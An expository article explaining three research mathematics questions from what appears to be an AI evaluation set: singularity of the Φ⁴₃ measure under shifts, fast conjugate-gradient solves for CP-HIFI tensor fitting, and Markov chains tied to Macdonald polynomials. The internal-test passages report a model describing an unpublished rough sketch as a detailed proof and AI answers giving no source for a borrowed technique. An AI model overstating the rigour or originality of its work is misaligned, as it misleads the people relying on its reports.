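The space is the three-dimensional torus, a unit cube in which anything that leaves through one face comes back in through the opposite one. The slides *Perturbation theory for the Φ⁴₃ model* (2023) start from a grid of points with a real number at each. Every configuration of numbers has an energy, and its probability density is proportional to $e^{-\text{energy}}$. The energy is high when neighbouring numbers differ a lot or when numbers are far from zero. As the grid becomes finer, the energy turns into the action

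$$S(\phi)=\int_{\mathbb T^3}\Bigl(\tfrac12|\nabla\phi|^2+\tfrac12\phi^2+\tfrac14\phi^4\Bigr)dx,$$

and the Φ⁴ measure $\mu$ ought to be $\frac1Ze^{-S(\phi)}d\phi$, where $Z$ makes the total probability 1.

Without the $\phi^4$ term, the formula describes the free field, whose particles do not interact. Adding the term gives one of the very few interacting quantum field theories that mathematicians can construct rigorously. Gasteratos and Selk (2025) note in *On the Onsager-Machlup functional of the Φ⁴-measure* that the same action also appears in statistical physics, for systems near a critical point.

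The formula for $\mu$ is only formal. The symbol $d\phi$ stands for a uniform measure on an infinite-dimensional space, and no such measure exists. The action is also undefined for a typical sample, which is too rough to have a fourth power.

The free field shows how rough they are. It is a sum of waves with independent Gaussian coefficients, and a wave of frequency $k$ has variance of about $1/(1+|k|^2)$. The variance of the field at a point is the sum of these variances over all frequencies. This sum is finite in one dimension, but in three dimensions there are about $r^2$ frequencies of size close to $r$, each contributing about $1/r^2$, so the sum over frequencies up to $N$ grows like $N$. A sample therefore has no value at any given point. It is a distribution, which has a well-defined average against every smooth function but cannot simply be squared or cubed.

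Renormalisation gives these powers a meaning. Keep only the frequencies up to $N$, call the result $\phi_N$, and let $c_N$ be its variance at a point. As $N$ grows, $\phi_N^2$ diverges but $\phi_N^2-c_N$ converges to a random distribution. The corresponding polynomial for the cube is

$$H_3(\phi_N;c_N)=\phi_N^3-3c_N\phi_N .$$

In the action, subtractions like these amount to a quadratic term $-\frac12C_N\phi_N^2$ whose coefficient tends to infinity. In two dimensions they are all that is needed. In three dimensions the interaction produces a further divergence, and the coefficient has to be

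$$C_N=3c_N-9c_{N,2},$$

where $c_{N,2}$ grows only like $\log N$. This much smaller correction decides Question 1.

### Equivalent and singular measures

Two measures are mutually singular if some event has probability 1 under one of them and probability 0 under the other. For example, a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 51% of the time each define a measure on sequences of tosses. For a thousand tosses, every sequence is possible with either coin, so the two measures are equivalent. For infinitely many tosses, the small differences add up and the measures are mutually singular, because the proportion of heads tends to one half with probability 1 for the fair coin and probability 0 for the other.

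Shifts work in the same way. If we add a number $h_k$ to the $k$th variable in an infinite list of independent Gaussian variables with variance 1, the new law is equivalent to the old one when $\sum h_k^2$ is finite, and otherwise the two are mutually singular. Adding $1/k$ to the $k$th variable gives an equivalent law, but adding $1/\sqrt k$ does not. More generally, by the Cameron–Martin theorem as stated in *Weak Poincaré Inequalities via Approximate Stochastic Localization* (2026), every shift of a Gaussian measure gives either an equivalent or a mutually singular measure. The shifts that give equivalent measures form the Cameron–Martin space.

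For the free field, the amplitude of a wave of frequency $k$ has variance about $1/(1+|k|^2)$, so the Cameron–Martin space consists of the functions $\psi$ for which $\int(|\nabla\psi|^2+\psi^2)\,dx$ is finite. This space contains every smooth function, so shifting the free field by any smooth function gives an equivalent measure.

The Φ⁴ measure is not Gaussian, so the theorem does not apply to it. Question 1 asks whether the law of $\Phi+\psi$ is equivalent to $\mu$ when $\Phi$ has law $\mu$ and $\psi$ is a smooth function that is not identically zero. The answer is no. The two laws are mutually singular for every such $\psi$, for any mass and any nonzero strength of the $\phi^4$ term.

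### Two borderline dimensions

In 1968 James Glimm constructed the energy operator of the three-dimensional theory and found that it acts on a different space of quantum states from the free theory's. In two dimensions, the two spaces can be identified naturally. Similarly, the Φ⁴ measure is equivalent to the free field measure in two dimensions and mutually singular with it in three.

Specialists accepted the three-dimensional statement long before anyone published a proof for the full measure. In *The Φ⁴₃ measure via Girsanov's theorem*, Barashkov and Gubinelli (2020) call the statement folklore and give a proof so that others can cite it. They add that Hairer had shown them a very similar unpublished proof at a conference in 2019.

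A rough calculation shows why the change happens at dimension 8/3. In dimension $d$, the correlation between the free field's values at two points a distance $r$ apart behaves like $r^{-(d-2)}$. A density for $\mu$ relative to the free field would involve the integral of the field's renormalised fourth power. The variance of that integral depends on the fourth power of the correlation, $r^{-4(d-2)}$, which is integrable near $r=0$ only if $4(d-2)<d$, or $d<8/3$.

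A related family of measures makes the statement about dimension 8/3 precise, even though a space cannot have that dimension. In *Singularity of solutions to singular SPDEs*, Hairer, Kusuoka and Nagoji (2024) keep the dimension $d$ an integer and vary an exponent $\sigma$ that controls how smooth the free field is. They show that the corresponding Φ⁴ measure is singular with respect to its free field when $\frac12d<\sigma\le\frac34d$. Setting $\sigma=2$, the value for the usual free field, in $\sigma=\frac34d$ gives $d=8/3$.

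This does not settle Hairer's question, because a measure can be singular with respect to the free field and still be equivalent to its own shifts. Multiplying the free field by 2 gives an example. In a comparison of $\mu$ with its shift, most of the fourth power cancels, since

$$(\Phi-\psi)^4-\Phi^4=-4\Phi^3\psi+6\Phi^2\psi^2-4\Phi\psi^3+\psi^4,$$

and the roughest remaining term is a cube. The same calculation with $r^{-3(d-2)}$ gives $3(d-2)<d$, or $d<3$. For smooth shifts, then, the borderline dimension is exactly 3, and the rough calculation does not say which side 3 itself falls on. The integral does diverge there, but only logarithmically.

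### A tempting argument

With only the frequencies up to $N$, everything is finite-dimensional and the densities exist. The shifted density divided by the original one is $e^{S(\Phi_N)-S(\Phi_N-\psi_N)}$, with the renormalised quadratic term included in $S$. Multiplying out, we find that the exponent is a sum of harmless terms and

$$\int\psi_N\,(\Phi_N^3-C_N\Phi_N)\,dx-\frac32\int\psi_N^2\,(\Phi_N^2-c_N)\,dx-\frac92\,c_{N,2}\int\psi_N^2\,dx .$$

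One might expect the first two integrals to converge, since both contain renormalised powers. The last integral tends to minus infinity, so the ratio of the densities seems to tend to zero, which suggests that the measures are mutually singular.

The conclusion is right, but Hairer and Jacopo Peroni, in their solution printed by Abouzaid and colleagues, point out two gaps in the argument. One is that $\Phi_N^3-C_N\Phi_N$ does not converge. If it did, the covariance of its limit would behave like $|x-y|^{-3}$, which is not integrable in three dimensions. So the exponent contains a random term that also diverges, and the argument does not rule out that this term offsets the other divergent term.

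The other gap is that densities can diverge while the measures converge. An example on the interval from 0 to 1 is the sequence of densities $e^{-f_n}$ with $f_n(x)=c_n+n\cos(nx)$, where the constant $c_n$ keeps the total probability near 1. For large $n$, the density consists of tall, narrow, evenly spaced spikes. These get closer together as $n$ grows, so the measures converge to the uniform measure even though the functions $f_n$ have no limit. We therefore can't conclude anything about the limit from bad behaviour of the ratio at every finite $N$.

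### A field that evolves in time

Hairer and Peroni avoid densities altogether. They find an event that has probability 1 under $\mu$ and probability 0 after the shift. To compute its probability under $\mu$, they need a concrete description of a typical sample, which they get from stochastic quantisation. This method treats the measure as the long-run law of a field that evolves in time according to

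$$\partial_tu=\Delta u-u-u^3+\infty\,u+\xi .$$

Here $\xi$ is white noise, a random force that is independent at different points and times, and "$\infty\,u$" stands for the renormalisation. If $u$ has law $\mu$ at the start, it has law $\mu$ at every later time. The cubic term makes the equation hard to interpret in three dimensions, and Hairer's theory of regularity structures first gave it a satisfactory meaning.

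At any fixed time, a solution with law $\mu$ splits into three parts, $u=Z-Y+v$:

- $Z$ solves the equation without the cube. It is Gaussian and as rough as the free field.
- $Y$ is the response of the same linear equation to the renormalised cube of $Z$. It is about one derivative smoother than $Z$.
- $v$ is the remainder, which is smoother still. Its roughest part is an explicit expression in $Z$, $Y$ and $v$ itself.

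Most of these objects appear in the solution as small tree diagrams, a standard notation in the field. Since $Z$ is Gaussian and $Y$ is a polynomial in Gaussian variables, one can compute their moments directly.

### The event that separates the two measures

Let $\langle f,\psi\rangle$ be the integral of $f\psi$ over the torus. For a number $\gamma$, the event $B^\gamma$ is that

$$(\log N)^{-\gamma}\,\bigl\langle H_3(u_N;c_N)+9c_{N,2}\,u_N,\;\psi\bigr\rangle\;\longrightarrow\;0$$

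as $N$ runs through the powers of 2. The expression in the first slot is $u_N^3-C_Nu_N$, the same cube that caused trouble in the heuristic. Dividing by a power of $\log N$ deals with the trouble.

To see that $B^\gamma$ has probability 1 under $\mu$, substitute $Z_N-Y_N+v_N$ for $u_N$ and expand the cube. Writing $:\!Z_N^2\!:$ for $Z_N^2-c_N$ and $:\!Z_N^3\!:$ for $H_3(Z_N;c_N)$, we get

$$:\!Z_N^3\!:\;-\;3:\!Z_N^2\!:Y_N\;+\;3:\!Z_N^2\!:v_N\;+\;\text{terms that vanish after division}.$$

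The two products in the middle diverge, but in a known way. Up to quantities with a finite limit, $:\!Z_N^2\!:Y_N$ equals $3c_{N,2}Z_N$, and $:\!Z_N^2\!:v_N$ equals $-3c_{N,2}(v_N-Y_N)$. With their coefficients, they add up to

$$-9c_{N,2}Z_N-9c_{N,2}(v_N-Y_N)=-9c_{N,2}\,u_N,$$

which exactly cancels the term $9c_{N,2}u_N$ in the definition of the event. Only $:\!Z_N^3\!:$ still diverges. Its average against $\psi$ has a variance that grows at most like $\log N$, so its typical size is at most about $\sqrt{\log N}$. Dividing by $(\log N)^\gamma$ sends it to zero if $\gamma>1/2$.

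Now add $\psi$ to the field. The expression in the event becomes the old one plus

$$3:\!u_N^2\!:\psi_N+3u_N\psi_N^2+\psi_N^3+9c_{N,2}\psi_N .$$

The first three terms have finite limits, so division by $(\log N)^\gamma$ removes them. The last contributes

$$9\,(\log N)^{-\gamma}\,c_{N,2}\,\langle\psi_N,\psi\rangle .$$

The inner product tends to $\int\psi^2\,dx$, which is positive. Since $c_{N,2}$ grows like $\log N$, the whole contribution grows like $(\log N)^{1-\gamma}$ and tends to infinity if $\gamma<1$. So $B^\gamma$ has probability 0 after the shift, and the measures are mutually singular.

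The logarithm in $c_{N,2}$ comes from a sum over pairs of frequencies $\omega_1,\omega_2$ up to size $N$, in which a typical term is roughly

$$\frac1{|\omega_1|^2\,|\omega_2|^2\,(|\omega_1|^2+|\omega_2|^2)} .$$

There are about $N^6$ pairs in which both frequencies have size between $N$ and $2N$. Each pair contributes about $N^{-6}$, so each doubling of $N$ adds roughly the same amount. The number of doublings is proportional to $\log N$.

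The exponent $\gamma$ has to be large enough to suppress random fluctuations of size $\sqrt{\log N}$ and small enough to keep a drift of size $\log N$ visible. Any value between 1/2 and 1 does both. At $\gamma=1$ the drift no longer diverges, but it stays away from zero, so the event would still separate the measures. For larger $\gamma$ the drift would vanish too, and the event would no longer separate them. The separation is extremely slow. For $N=2^{100}$ and $\gamma=3/4$, $\log N$ is about 69. Ignoring constants, dividing by $(\log N)^\gamma$ leaves fluctuations of about 0.35 and a drift of about 2.9. No simulation could come near that resolution, but the theorem doesn't depend on one because it is about the limit.

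Restricting $N$ to powers of 2 makes the convergence hold with probability 1. Large fluctuations become rarer as $N$ grows, and along this sequence their probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many occur.

### Where the method comes from and what the result is for

The solution relies heavily on the 2024 paper by Hairer and colleagues, which compares the law of $u$ at a fixed time with the law of $Z$. They propose a rule of thumb that the two laws are mutually singular if $u-Z$ lies outside the Cameron–Martin space of $Z$. For the Φ⁴ field in three dimensions, $u-Z$ has only about half a derivative, while functions in that space need a full one. The rule does not follow from the Cameron–Martin theorem, because $u-Z$ depends on $Z$, and the rule has exceptions. One is the KPZ equation, a model of growing surfaces, where $u-Z$ lies just outside the Cameron–Martin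 space but the long-run law is the same as that of the linear equation. There the constant corresponding to $c_{N,2}$ is zero by symmetry, so there is no drift to detect.

Their separating event uses a renormalised fourth power where Question 1 uses a cube. This matches the calculation of the two borderline dimensions. In their own borderline case they also divide by $(\log N)^\gamma$ with $\gamma$ between 1/2 and 1. Hairer and Peroni add the comparison of $\mu$ with its shift and the cancellation that turns the diverging products into a multiple of $u_N$.

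The longer paper behind the question is Hairer and Peroni's "Quasi shift invariance of Φ⁴ measures". A measure is quasi-invariant under a shift if the shifted measure is equivalent to it. The paper does not seem to be public as of December 2026, but its title and the remarks about dimension suggest that it also covers cases where quasi-invariance holds.

Much of calculus on infinite-dimensional spaces depends on quasi-invariance. *Weak Poincaré Inequalities via Approximate Stochastic Localization* explains that the Cameron–Martin space of a Gaussian measure supplies the directions in which one can define gradients. Many useful functions on infinite-dimensional spaces are defined only up to events of probability zero. If a shift turns such an event into one of positive probability, one cannot meaningfully compare the function's values before and after the shift. For the three-dimensional Φ⁴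 measure, this problem arises for every nonzero smooth shift.

Gasteratos and Selk met a similar obstacle when they tried to recover the action from the measure. They compared the probabilities of small neighbourhoods of two functions $z_1$ and $z_2$. In one dimension, the ratio tends to $e^{S(z_2)-S(z_1)}$ as the neighbourhoods shrink, as expected from the formal density. This also holds in two dimensions if the neighbourhoods also control the renormalised powers. In three dimensions, the natural version of this construction yields an action that is 0 at the zero function and infinite at every other smooth function. They could recover the correct action only by shrinking the neighbourhoods and raising the frequency cutoff together, at matched rates.

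Barashkov and Gubinelli offer a partial substitute for the missing reference measure. They add to the free field a random function built from the field itself, and show that the Φ⁴ measure has a density relative to the distribution of the sum.

### The internal tests and the note on Hairer's homepage

The proof sketch on Hairer's homepage is a note titled "Φ⁴₃ is orthogonal to GFF". Here "orthogonal" means mutually singular, and GFF is the Gaussian free field. Hairer and colleagues date the note to 2017 in their list of references, but a copy dated September 2022 also circulated.

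Although its title mentions only the free field, the note is very useful for Question 1. A public attempt by Wolz and Althöfer (2026), *Rigorous Proof of Mutual Singularity for the Φ⁴₃ Measure*, relies on the note for the claim that an event much like $B^{3/4}$ has probability 1 under $\mu$. Proving this claim is the hard half of the argument, and the rest is essentially expanding a cube.

In the internal tests, GPT-5.2 Pro found the publicly available note and gave the right answer. It quoted the note and described it as containing a detailed proof. According to Hairer's comments in Abouzaid and colleagues, the note contains only a rough sketch, and mathematicians do not accept a result on the basis of a rough sketch in an unpublished note. The model did not do the routine but lengthy work of justifying each step.

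In other runs, the model assumed that the Φ⁴ measure is equivalent to the free field. The rest of the argument was correct. If $\mu$ is equivalent to the free field, then its shift is equivalent to the shifted free field, which is equivalent to the free field and hence to $\mu$. This proof is valid in two dimensions, but in three dimensions the premise is false, as Hairer states in the title of his note. *A First Proof Sprint* includes a public attempt that also reaches the answer yes, again using absolute continuity and the Cameron–Martin theorem.

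## Kolda's question on fitting tensors with missing data (Question 10)

Tamara Kolda asks for a faster algorithm for solving a large linear system. The system must be solved many times to fit a simple model to a large table of measurements in which most entries are missing and at least one index, such as time, is continuous.

### CP decomposition

*Guaranteed Functional Tensor Singular Value Decomposition* (Han, Shi and Zhang, 2021) analyses the gut bacteria of 42 infants over their first two years. The data form a 42 × 50 × 19 tensor of 39,900 counts, indexed by infant, bacterial genus and sampling time.

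The CP decomposition (short for canonical polyadic) approximates a tensor like this by a sum of $r$ rank-one tensors:

$$\mathcal T(i,j,t)\approx\sum_{\ell=1}^{r}a_\ell(i)\,b_\ell(j)\,c_\ell(t).$$

Each term is a pattern in the data. The vector $a_\ell$ describes how strongly each infant shows the pattern, $b_\ell$ which bacteria are involved, and $c_\ell$ how it changes over time. With three terms, 333 numbers approximate the 39,900 counts. CP combines each $a_\ell$ only with the $b_\ell$ and $c_\ell$ from the same term, whereas the Tucker decomposition from Question 9 has a core tensor that can combine any $a$ with any $b$ and any $c$.

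A program usually fits the model by starting with initial guesses for all three sets of numbers, then holding two sets fixed while it finds the best values for the third by least squares. It does this for each set in turn, repeating the cycle until the fit stops improving.

### Making time continuous

An ordinary CP fit treats the sampling times as unrelated labels, so shuffling them would not change the quality of the fit, even though bacteria counts in March are related to those in April. *Tensor Decomposition Meets RKHS* (Larsen, Kolda and colleagues, 2024) introduced CP-HIFI, which replaces some of the lists of numbers with smooth functions. "HIFI" stands for "hybrid infinite and finite", since a function has infinitely many values.

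The user describes the functions with a kernel, which says how closely the values at two times should be related. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel

$$\mathcal K(s,t)=e^{-(s-t)^2/2\sigma^2},$$

which is 1 when the times coincide and close to 0 when they are far apart. Each kernel determines a space of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (the RKHS of the paper's title), and a measure of size that penalises functions for wiggling. This space is infinite-dimensional, but the representer theorem says that the best-fitting function always has the form

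$$c_\ell(t)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}W_{j\ell}\,\mathcal K(t,t_j),$$

where $t_1,\dots,t_n$ are the sampling times. With a Gaussian kernel, this is a sum of $n$ bumps, one centred at each sampling time. The program only has to find their heights, which form an $n\times r$ matrix $W$. If $K$ is the $n\times n$ matrix of kernel values between the sampling times, the functions' values at those times are the entries of $KW$.

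The kernel matters most when the samples are unaligned. If the infants had come in on different days, a table with a layer for each of the 730 days would be at least 97% empty, because an infant with 19 samples has data on at most 19 days. Ordinary CP can skip missing entries, but it would have very little data for each day, and nothing in it would make neighbouring days similar.

Larsen and colleagues used an artificial $4\times3$ array of functions to show how sensitive CP is to this. They sampled all twelve functions at the same twelve times, with some noise, and CP recovered the underlying patterns well. Then they added one sample of one function at a new time, which created a layer with one known value and eleven missing ones. CP's time curves became erratic at that point. Adding an extra sample for every function made the CP curves much worse but arguably improved the CP-HIFI curves.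 With all the samples unaligned, CP-HIFI came closest of all to the true functions.

Tang, Kolda and Zhang (2024) studied tensors with three indices, one of them continuous, in *Tensor Decomposition with Unaligned Observations*. They used sketching, which solves a smaller, randomly compressed version of the problem, and tried their methods on data about bacteria in early childhood.

### The linear system

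Question 10 is about the step that updates $W$ while everything else stays fixed. The model's value for the entry at infant $i$, genus $j$ and time $t$ is $kWz^T$, where $k$ is the row of $K$ for time $t$ and $z$ is the row of $r$ products $a_\ell(i)b_\ell(j)$. The best $W$ minimises the sum of the squared errors over the $q$ known entries, plus $\lambda$ times the penalty for wiggling.

Write $w$ for the entries of $W$ in one long column and $y$ for the known values. Let $F$ be the matrix with a row for each known entry, containing all $nr$ products of a number in $z$ with a number in $k$. (Such a row is the Kronecker product $z\otimes k$.) Setting the derivative to zero gives

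$$\bigl[F^TF+\lambda(I_r\otimes K)\bigr]w=F^Ty,$$

where $I_r\otimes K$ consists of $r$ copies of $K$ along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

The corresponding step for the infants is easy because it splits into a separate small problem for each infant. The kernel links all the sampling times, so this system does not split. It has $nr$ unknowns, and a standard solver needs about $n^3r^3$ operations. Larsen and colleagues expected this to be the main bottleneck when data are missing.

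With $n=100$ times, $r=10$ patterns and $q=100{,}000$ known entries, solving for the 1,000 unknowns takes about $10^9$ operations, ignoring constant factors as in all the counts below. Multiplying out $F^TF$ in the obvious way takes about $qn^2r^2$, or $10^{11}$, so preparing the system takes 100 times as many operations as solving it. The alternating procedure repeats both steps every time it returns to $W$.

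The system may also have more than one solution, because the matrix $K$ is only positive semidefinite. If $K$ has an eigenvalue of zero, adding the corresponding eigenvector to a column of $W$ changes neither the fit nor the penalty. Even when $K$ is invertible, closely spaced times make its neighbouring rows almost identical. The remedy is to add a small multiple $\rho I$ of the identity to the system's matrix, which makes every eigenvalue positive.

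### The reference solution

Kolda's question specifies the conjugate gradient method, which improves a guess step by step. Each iteration multiplies the system's matrix by one vector, so a program that can compute these products never needs to form the matrix. The method takes few iterations if the eigenvalues are close together. A preconditioner, which is an approximation to the matrix that is easy to invert, helps to bring them together.

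In the reference solution, printed by Abouzaid and colleagues, Johannes Brust and Kolda first diagonalise the kernel matrix as $K=UDU^T$, which they need to do only once. They then solve for $U^TW$ instead of $W$, which makes the penalty a diagonal matrix. This change of variables is a rotation, so it leaves the system's eigenvalues unchanged, although they describe the new system as potentially better conditioned. Any benefit must come from making a diagonal preconditioner more accurate.

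They then avoid forming $F$ with three identities. Let $\hat Z$ and $\hat K$ be the matrices whose rows are the $z$ and $k$ of each known entry, and let $*$ mean multiplying two matrices entry by entry. For an $n\times r$ matrix $X$ with entries $x$ in one long column, and any list $v$ of $q$ numbers,

$$\begin{aligned}Fx&=(\hat Z*\hat KX)\mathbf 1,\\ F^Tv&=\operatorname{vec}\bigl(\hat K^T\operatorname{diag}(v)\hat Z\bigr),\\ \operatorname{diag}(F^TF)&=\operatorname{vec}\bigl((\hat K*\hat K)^T(\hat Z*\hat Z)\bigr).\end{aligned}$$

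Here $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, and $\operatorname{vec}$ stacks the columns of a matrix. The first identity computes $kXz^T$ for every known entry, and the second applies the transpose of that map, so together they give $F^TFx$. The third gives the diagonal of $F^TF$, from which Brust and Kolda build their preconditioner. In the rotated system they use the same identities with rows of $UD$ in place of rows of $K$.

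Each iteration takes about $qnr$ operations, or $10^8$ in the example, so 50 iterations take $5\times10^9$. Brust and Kolda allow another $10^9$ for the preconditioner. The total of $6\times10^9$ is about a seventeenth of the number a direct solve needs. The solution also needs much less memory, since $F$ alone would have 100 million entries.

The text around the first identity mistakenly gives its operation count as $q(n+r)$, which omits the $qnr$ operations for the multiplication $\hat KX$. The table of operation counts at the end has the right figure. The AI answers reduced the number of operations needed for this multiplication.

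### The improvement found in the internal tests

Both models solved the problem, and Kolda judged the best answer to be better than her own. It contained an insight that she had not yet had, which she called "obvious in hindsight."

In the example, the matrix $\hat K$ has 100,000 rows but only 100 distinct ones, because there are only 100 sampling times. Computing $\hat KX$ therefore repeats each row's calculation about a thousand times. The AI answer multiplies $K$ by $X$ first, which takes order $n^2r$ operations. For each known entry, it then looks up the matching row of $KX$ and combines it with $z$, which takes order $r$ operations. For the reverse product, it first adds up the contributions of all the entries that share a time, then multiplies by $K$. The number of operations per iteration falls from order $qnr$ to order $n^2r+qr$, or from $10^8$ to about $10^6$ in the example.

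The same observation would speed up the direct method. Grouping the rows of $F$ by sampling time reduces the number of operations needed to form $F^TF$ from $10^{11}$ to about $10^8$, and the direct solution then takes about $10^9$ operations in total. That is fewer than the reference solution needs for 50 iterations, but still far more than the AI answer needs.

The answers cited no source for the idea. Kolda became suspicious because the two models' solutions were so similar. She searched for "subsampled kronecker product matvec" and found it in *Fast Kronecker product kernel methods via generalized vec trick* (Airola and Pahikkala, 2016). That paper is about predicting relations between pairs of things, such as whether a drug acts on a protein, when only some of the pairs have been tested. The "vec trick" is the identity

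$$(N^T\otimes M)\operatorname{vec}(Q)=\operatorname{vec}(MQN),$$

which replaces one enormous matrix with two small ones. Airola and Pahikkala extended it to the case where only some rows and columns of the Kronecker product are present. Their algorithm also multiplies by one factor first, then computes only the entries that it needs, and it chooses whichever order is cheaper.

The models may have reproduced this idea from their training data, found it online or worked it out independently. The idea is so short that the answers alone are not enough to tell which. Kolda said she planned to borrow parts of the AI solution and hoped to do better at crediting the ideas.

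Two correct answers to Question 10 can differ a hundredfold in the computation they require, unlike a yes/no lemma, which any valid proof settles. The person marking the answers has to decide how much that difference matters. Kolda, for example, did not fault the AI answer for leaving out her change of variables.

The question specifies much of the design. It names the solver, asks for a preconditioner and an analysis of computational complexity, and rules out any computation in which the work grows with the full size of the table. An answer still has to explain how to compute the products and which preconditioner to use. The number of iterations depends on the data, and the reference solution does not prove an upper bound on it. Brust and Kolda say only that they expect it not to be too large, so the case for the method depends partly on experiments.

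### The finished paper

Brust and Kolda have now released the paper containing the problem, *Fast and Accurate CP-HIFI Tensor Decompositions* (2026). They adopt the AI answers' order of multiplication and drop the change of variables. They credit the AI systems, cite Airola and Pahikkala, and trace the technique to a 2014 paper by Pahikkala alone, which they say treats "exactly our problem".

They also replace their diagonal preconditioner with one that several AI answers had suggested. If no entries were missing, $F^TF$ would equal $V\otimes K^2$, where $V$ is an $r\times r$ matrix that is cheap to compute from the fixed factors. When only a fraction $\gamma$ of the entries is known, and these are spread fairly evenly, $F^TF$ should be roughly $\gamma$ times as large. The new preconditioner is therefore

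$$\gamma(V\otimes K^2)+\lambda(I_r\otimes K)+\rho I.$$

Diagonalising $K$ and $V$ individually is enough to diagonalise all three terms at once, so the preconditioner is easy to invert. In the running example, 50 iterations of the new method take about $6\times10^7$ operations, a hundredth of the reference solution's total.

Brust and Kolda tested the method on a simulation of fluid flowing past an obstacle, with two indices for position and one for time. They kept 50,000 of its 13.5 million values, or 0.37%, and treated all three indices as continuous. With 25 patterns, the new method was more than 253 times faster than the direct method, and the two reconstructions looked much alike. The largest speed-up in all their experiments was about 500 times. The direct method they used does not group the rows by sampling time, and doing so would narrow the gap somewhat. Conjugate gradients without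 the preconditioner took more iterations, and were less accurate when there were many patterns.

Another experiment tested how little data CP-HIFI needs. The full dataset was 61,305 fluorescence measurements of five mixtures of three chemicals, and its correct decomposition has one pattern per chemical. Given 2,500 of these values, both CP-HIFI and a standard method for missing data found the three patterns. Given 1,000, CP-HIFI still found all three easily, while the standard method got only one roughly right. Given 500, less than 1% of the data, CP-HIFI's patterns were slightly off and the standard method failed completely.

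Users usually want patterns without negative values for data such as video, where a negative brightness makes no sense. The new solvers cannot yet guarantee this, and Brust and Kolda leave it for future work.

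## Williams's question on Markov chains and Macdonald polynomials (Question 3)

Lauren Williams asks whether a random process can rearrange labelled particles so that the long-run share of time it spends in each arrangement equals a ratio of two polynomials from algebra. The answer is yes, and most of the difficulty is in finding its rules.

### Particles on a ring

A Markov chain moves at random among a set of states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Suppose a chain has two states, A and B, and at each step moves from A to B with probability 2/3 and from B to A with probability 1/3. If it is in A with probability 1/3 and in B with probability 2/3, then a move from A to B and a move from B to A each have probability 2/9, so the probabilities of being in A and B are the same after the next step. Probabilities that stay the same in this way are called a stationary distribution.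 Each chain in this section has only one, and it gives the long-run share of time the chain spends in each state.

The asymmetric simple exclusion process (ASEP) is a Markov chain in which particles hop along a row of sites, with at most one particle per site. Physicists and probabilists have studied it since the late 1960s. *From multiline queues to Macdonald polynomials via the exclusion process* (Corteel, Mandelshtam and Williams, 2018) studies a version with $n$ sites in a ring and particles labelled by numbers, where 0 stands for an empty site. At each step, the chain picks one of the $n$ neighbouring pairs at random. The two labels swap places if the larger is on the right, and swap with probability $t$, a fixed number between 0 and 1, if the larger is on the left.

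The labels 2, 1 and 0 can be arranged on three sites in six ways. For $t=1/2$, (2, 1, 0) and its rotations each have stationary probability 5/27, and (2, 0, 1) and its rotations each have stationary probability 4/27.

### Macdonald polynomials and multiline queues

A partition is a list of whole numbers in decreasing order, with repeats allowed, such as $\lambda=(2,1,0)$. In the late 1980s Ian Macdonald defined a polynomial $P_\lambda(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ for each partition. It is symmetric, so swapping variables does not change it, and its coefficients depend on two parameters, $q$ and $t$. Special values of these parameters give several older families of polynomials that algebraists use.

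In 2015 Luigi Cantini, Jan de Gier and Michael Wheeler connected these polynomials to the exclusion process. $P_\lambda$ is a sum of "ASEP polynomials" $F_\mu$, one for each arrangement $\mu$ of the labels in $\lambda$. When $q$ and all the $x_i$ equal 1, the stationary probability of $\mu$ is $F_\mu/P_\lambda$.

Corteel and colleagues then found a formula for the polynomials in terms of diagrams called multiline queues. Pablo Ferrari and James Martin had introduced these diagrams for $t=0$, and Martin had extended them to other values of $t$. The formula uses a version with slightly stricter rules than Martin's and usually fewer diagrams, as Mandelshtam (2025) explains in *New formulas for Macdonald polynomials*.

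For $\lambda=(2,1,0)$, a multiline queue has a top row with one ball, the customer, and a bottom row with two balls, the services. If a service is directly below the customer, the customer takes it. Otherwise the customer moves right around the ring, taking each service it reaches with probability $1-t$, until it has taken one. That service gets the label 2 and the other gets the label 1.

To produce the arrangement (2, 1, 0), the services must be in columns 1 and 2, and the customer must take the one in column 1. A customer in column 1 is certain to do so, and a customer in column 3 does so with probability $1/(1+t)$. Each ball in column $i$ contributes a factor $x_i$, so at $q=1$

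$$F_{(2,1,0)}=x_1x_2\cdot x_1+x_1x_2\cdot\frac{x_3}{1+t}.$$

When every $x_i$ is 1 and $t=1/2$, this equals 5/3. The sum over all six arrangements is $P_\lambda$, which at $q=1$ equals the sum of the three variables times the sum of their pairwise products. Here that product is $3\times3=9$, and dividing 5/3 by 9 gives 5/27 again.

### A process for unequal variables

The exclusion process explains these polynomials only when all the $x_i$ are equal. Ayyer, Martin and Williams (2024), in *The inhomogeneous t-PushTASEP and Macdonald polynomials at q=1*, looked for a process in which $x_i$ describes site $i$. One could let the hopping rates of the exclusion process vary from site to site, but specialists do not expect the result to have good algebraic properties. They therefore used a different process, the t-Push TASEP. (The extra T stands for "totally", because the particles move in only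 one direction.)

Each site $j$ has a bell that rings at random times, at an average rate of $1/x_j$. When it rings, the particle there leaves and moves clockwise. Each time it reaches a particle with a smaller label, it takes that particle's place with probability $1-t$. Otherwise it moves on, going round the ring several times if necessary. An empty site counts as a particle with the smallest label. The displaced particle moves in the same way, and this continues until a particle lands on an empty site. If the bell rings at an empty site, nothing happens.

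For any positive $x_i$, the stationary probability of $\mu$ is $F_\mu/P_\lambda$ at $q=1$. Particles take places much as customers take services in a multiline queue, and the proof uses this resemblance to match one cascade with the step from one row of the queue to the next.

### What Knop and Sahi added

All the terms of $P_\lambda$ have the same degree. In 1996 Friedrich Knop and Siddhartha Sahi introduced interpolation Macdonald polynomials $P^*_\lambda$, which also have terms of lower degree. Their definition assigns a point to each partition and requires $P^*_\lambda$ to vanish at the points of all other partitions whose sum is no larger than that of $\lambda$. For example, $P_{(1,0)}$ is $x_1+x_2$, and

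$$P^*_{(1,0)}=x_1+x_2-1-\frac1t,$$

which is zero at $(1/t,1)$, the point of the partition (0, 0).

Ben Dali and Williams (2025), in *A combinatorial formula for interpolation Macdonald polynomials*, split $P^*_\lambda$ into interpolation ASEP polynomials $F^*_\mu$, again one for each arrangement. In the example, these are $F^*_{(1,0)}=x_1-1/t$ and $F^*_{(0,1)}=x_2-1$. They also found a formula for $F^*_\mu$ using signed multiline queues, which have an extra layer below each ordinary one. Some balls in these extra layers carry a minus sign, and at $q=1$ a negative ball contributes $-1/t^{n-1}$ instead of a variable. They knew of only one earlier combinatorial formula for $P^*_\lambda$, due to Andrei Okounkov, and its coefficients are complicated to compute.

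### The question and its trivial answers

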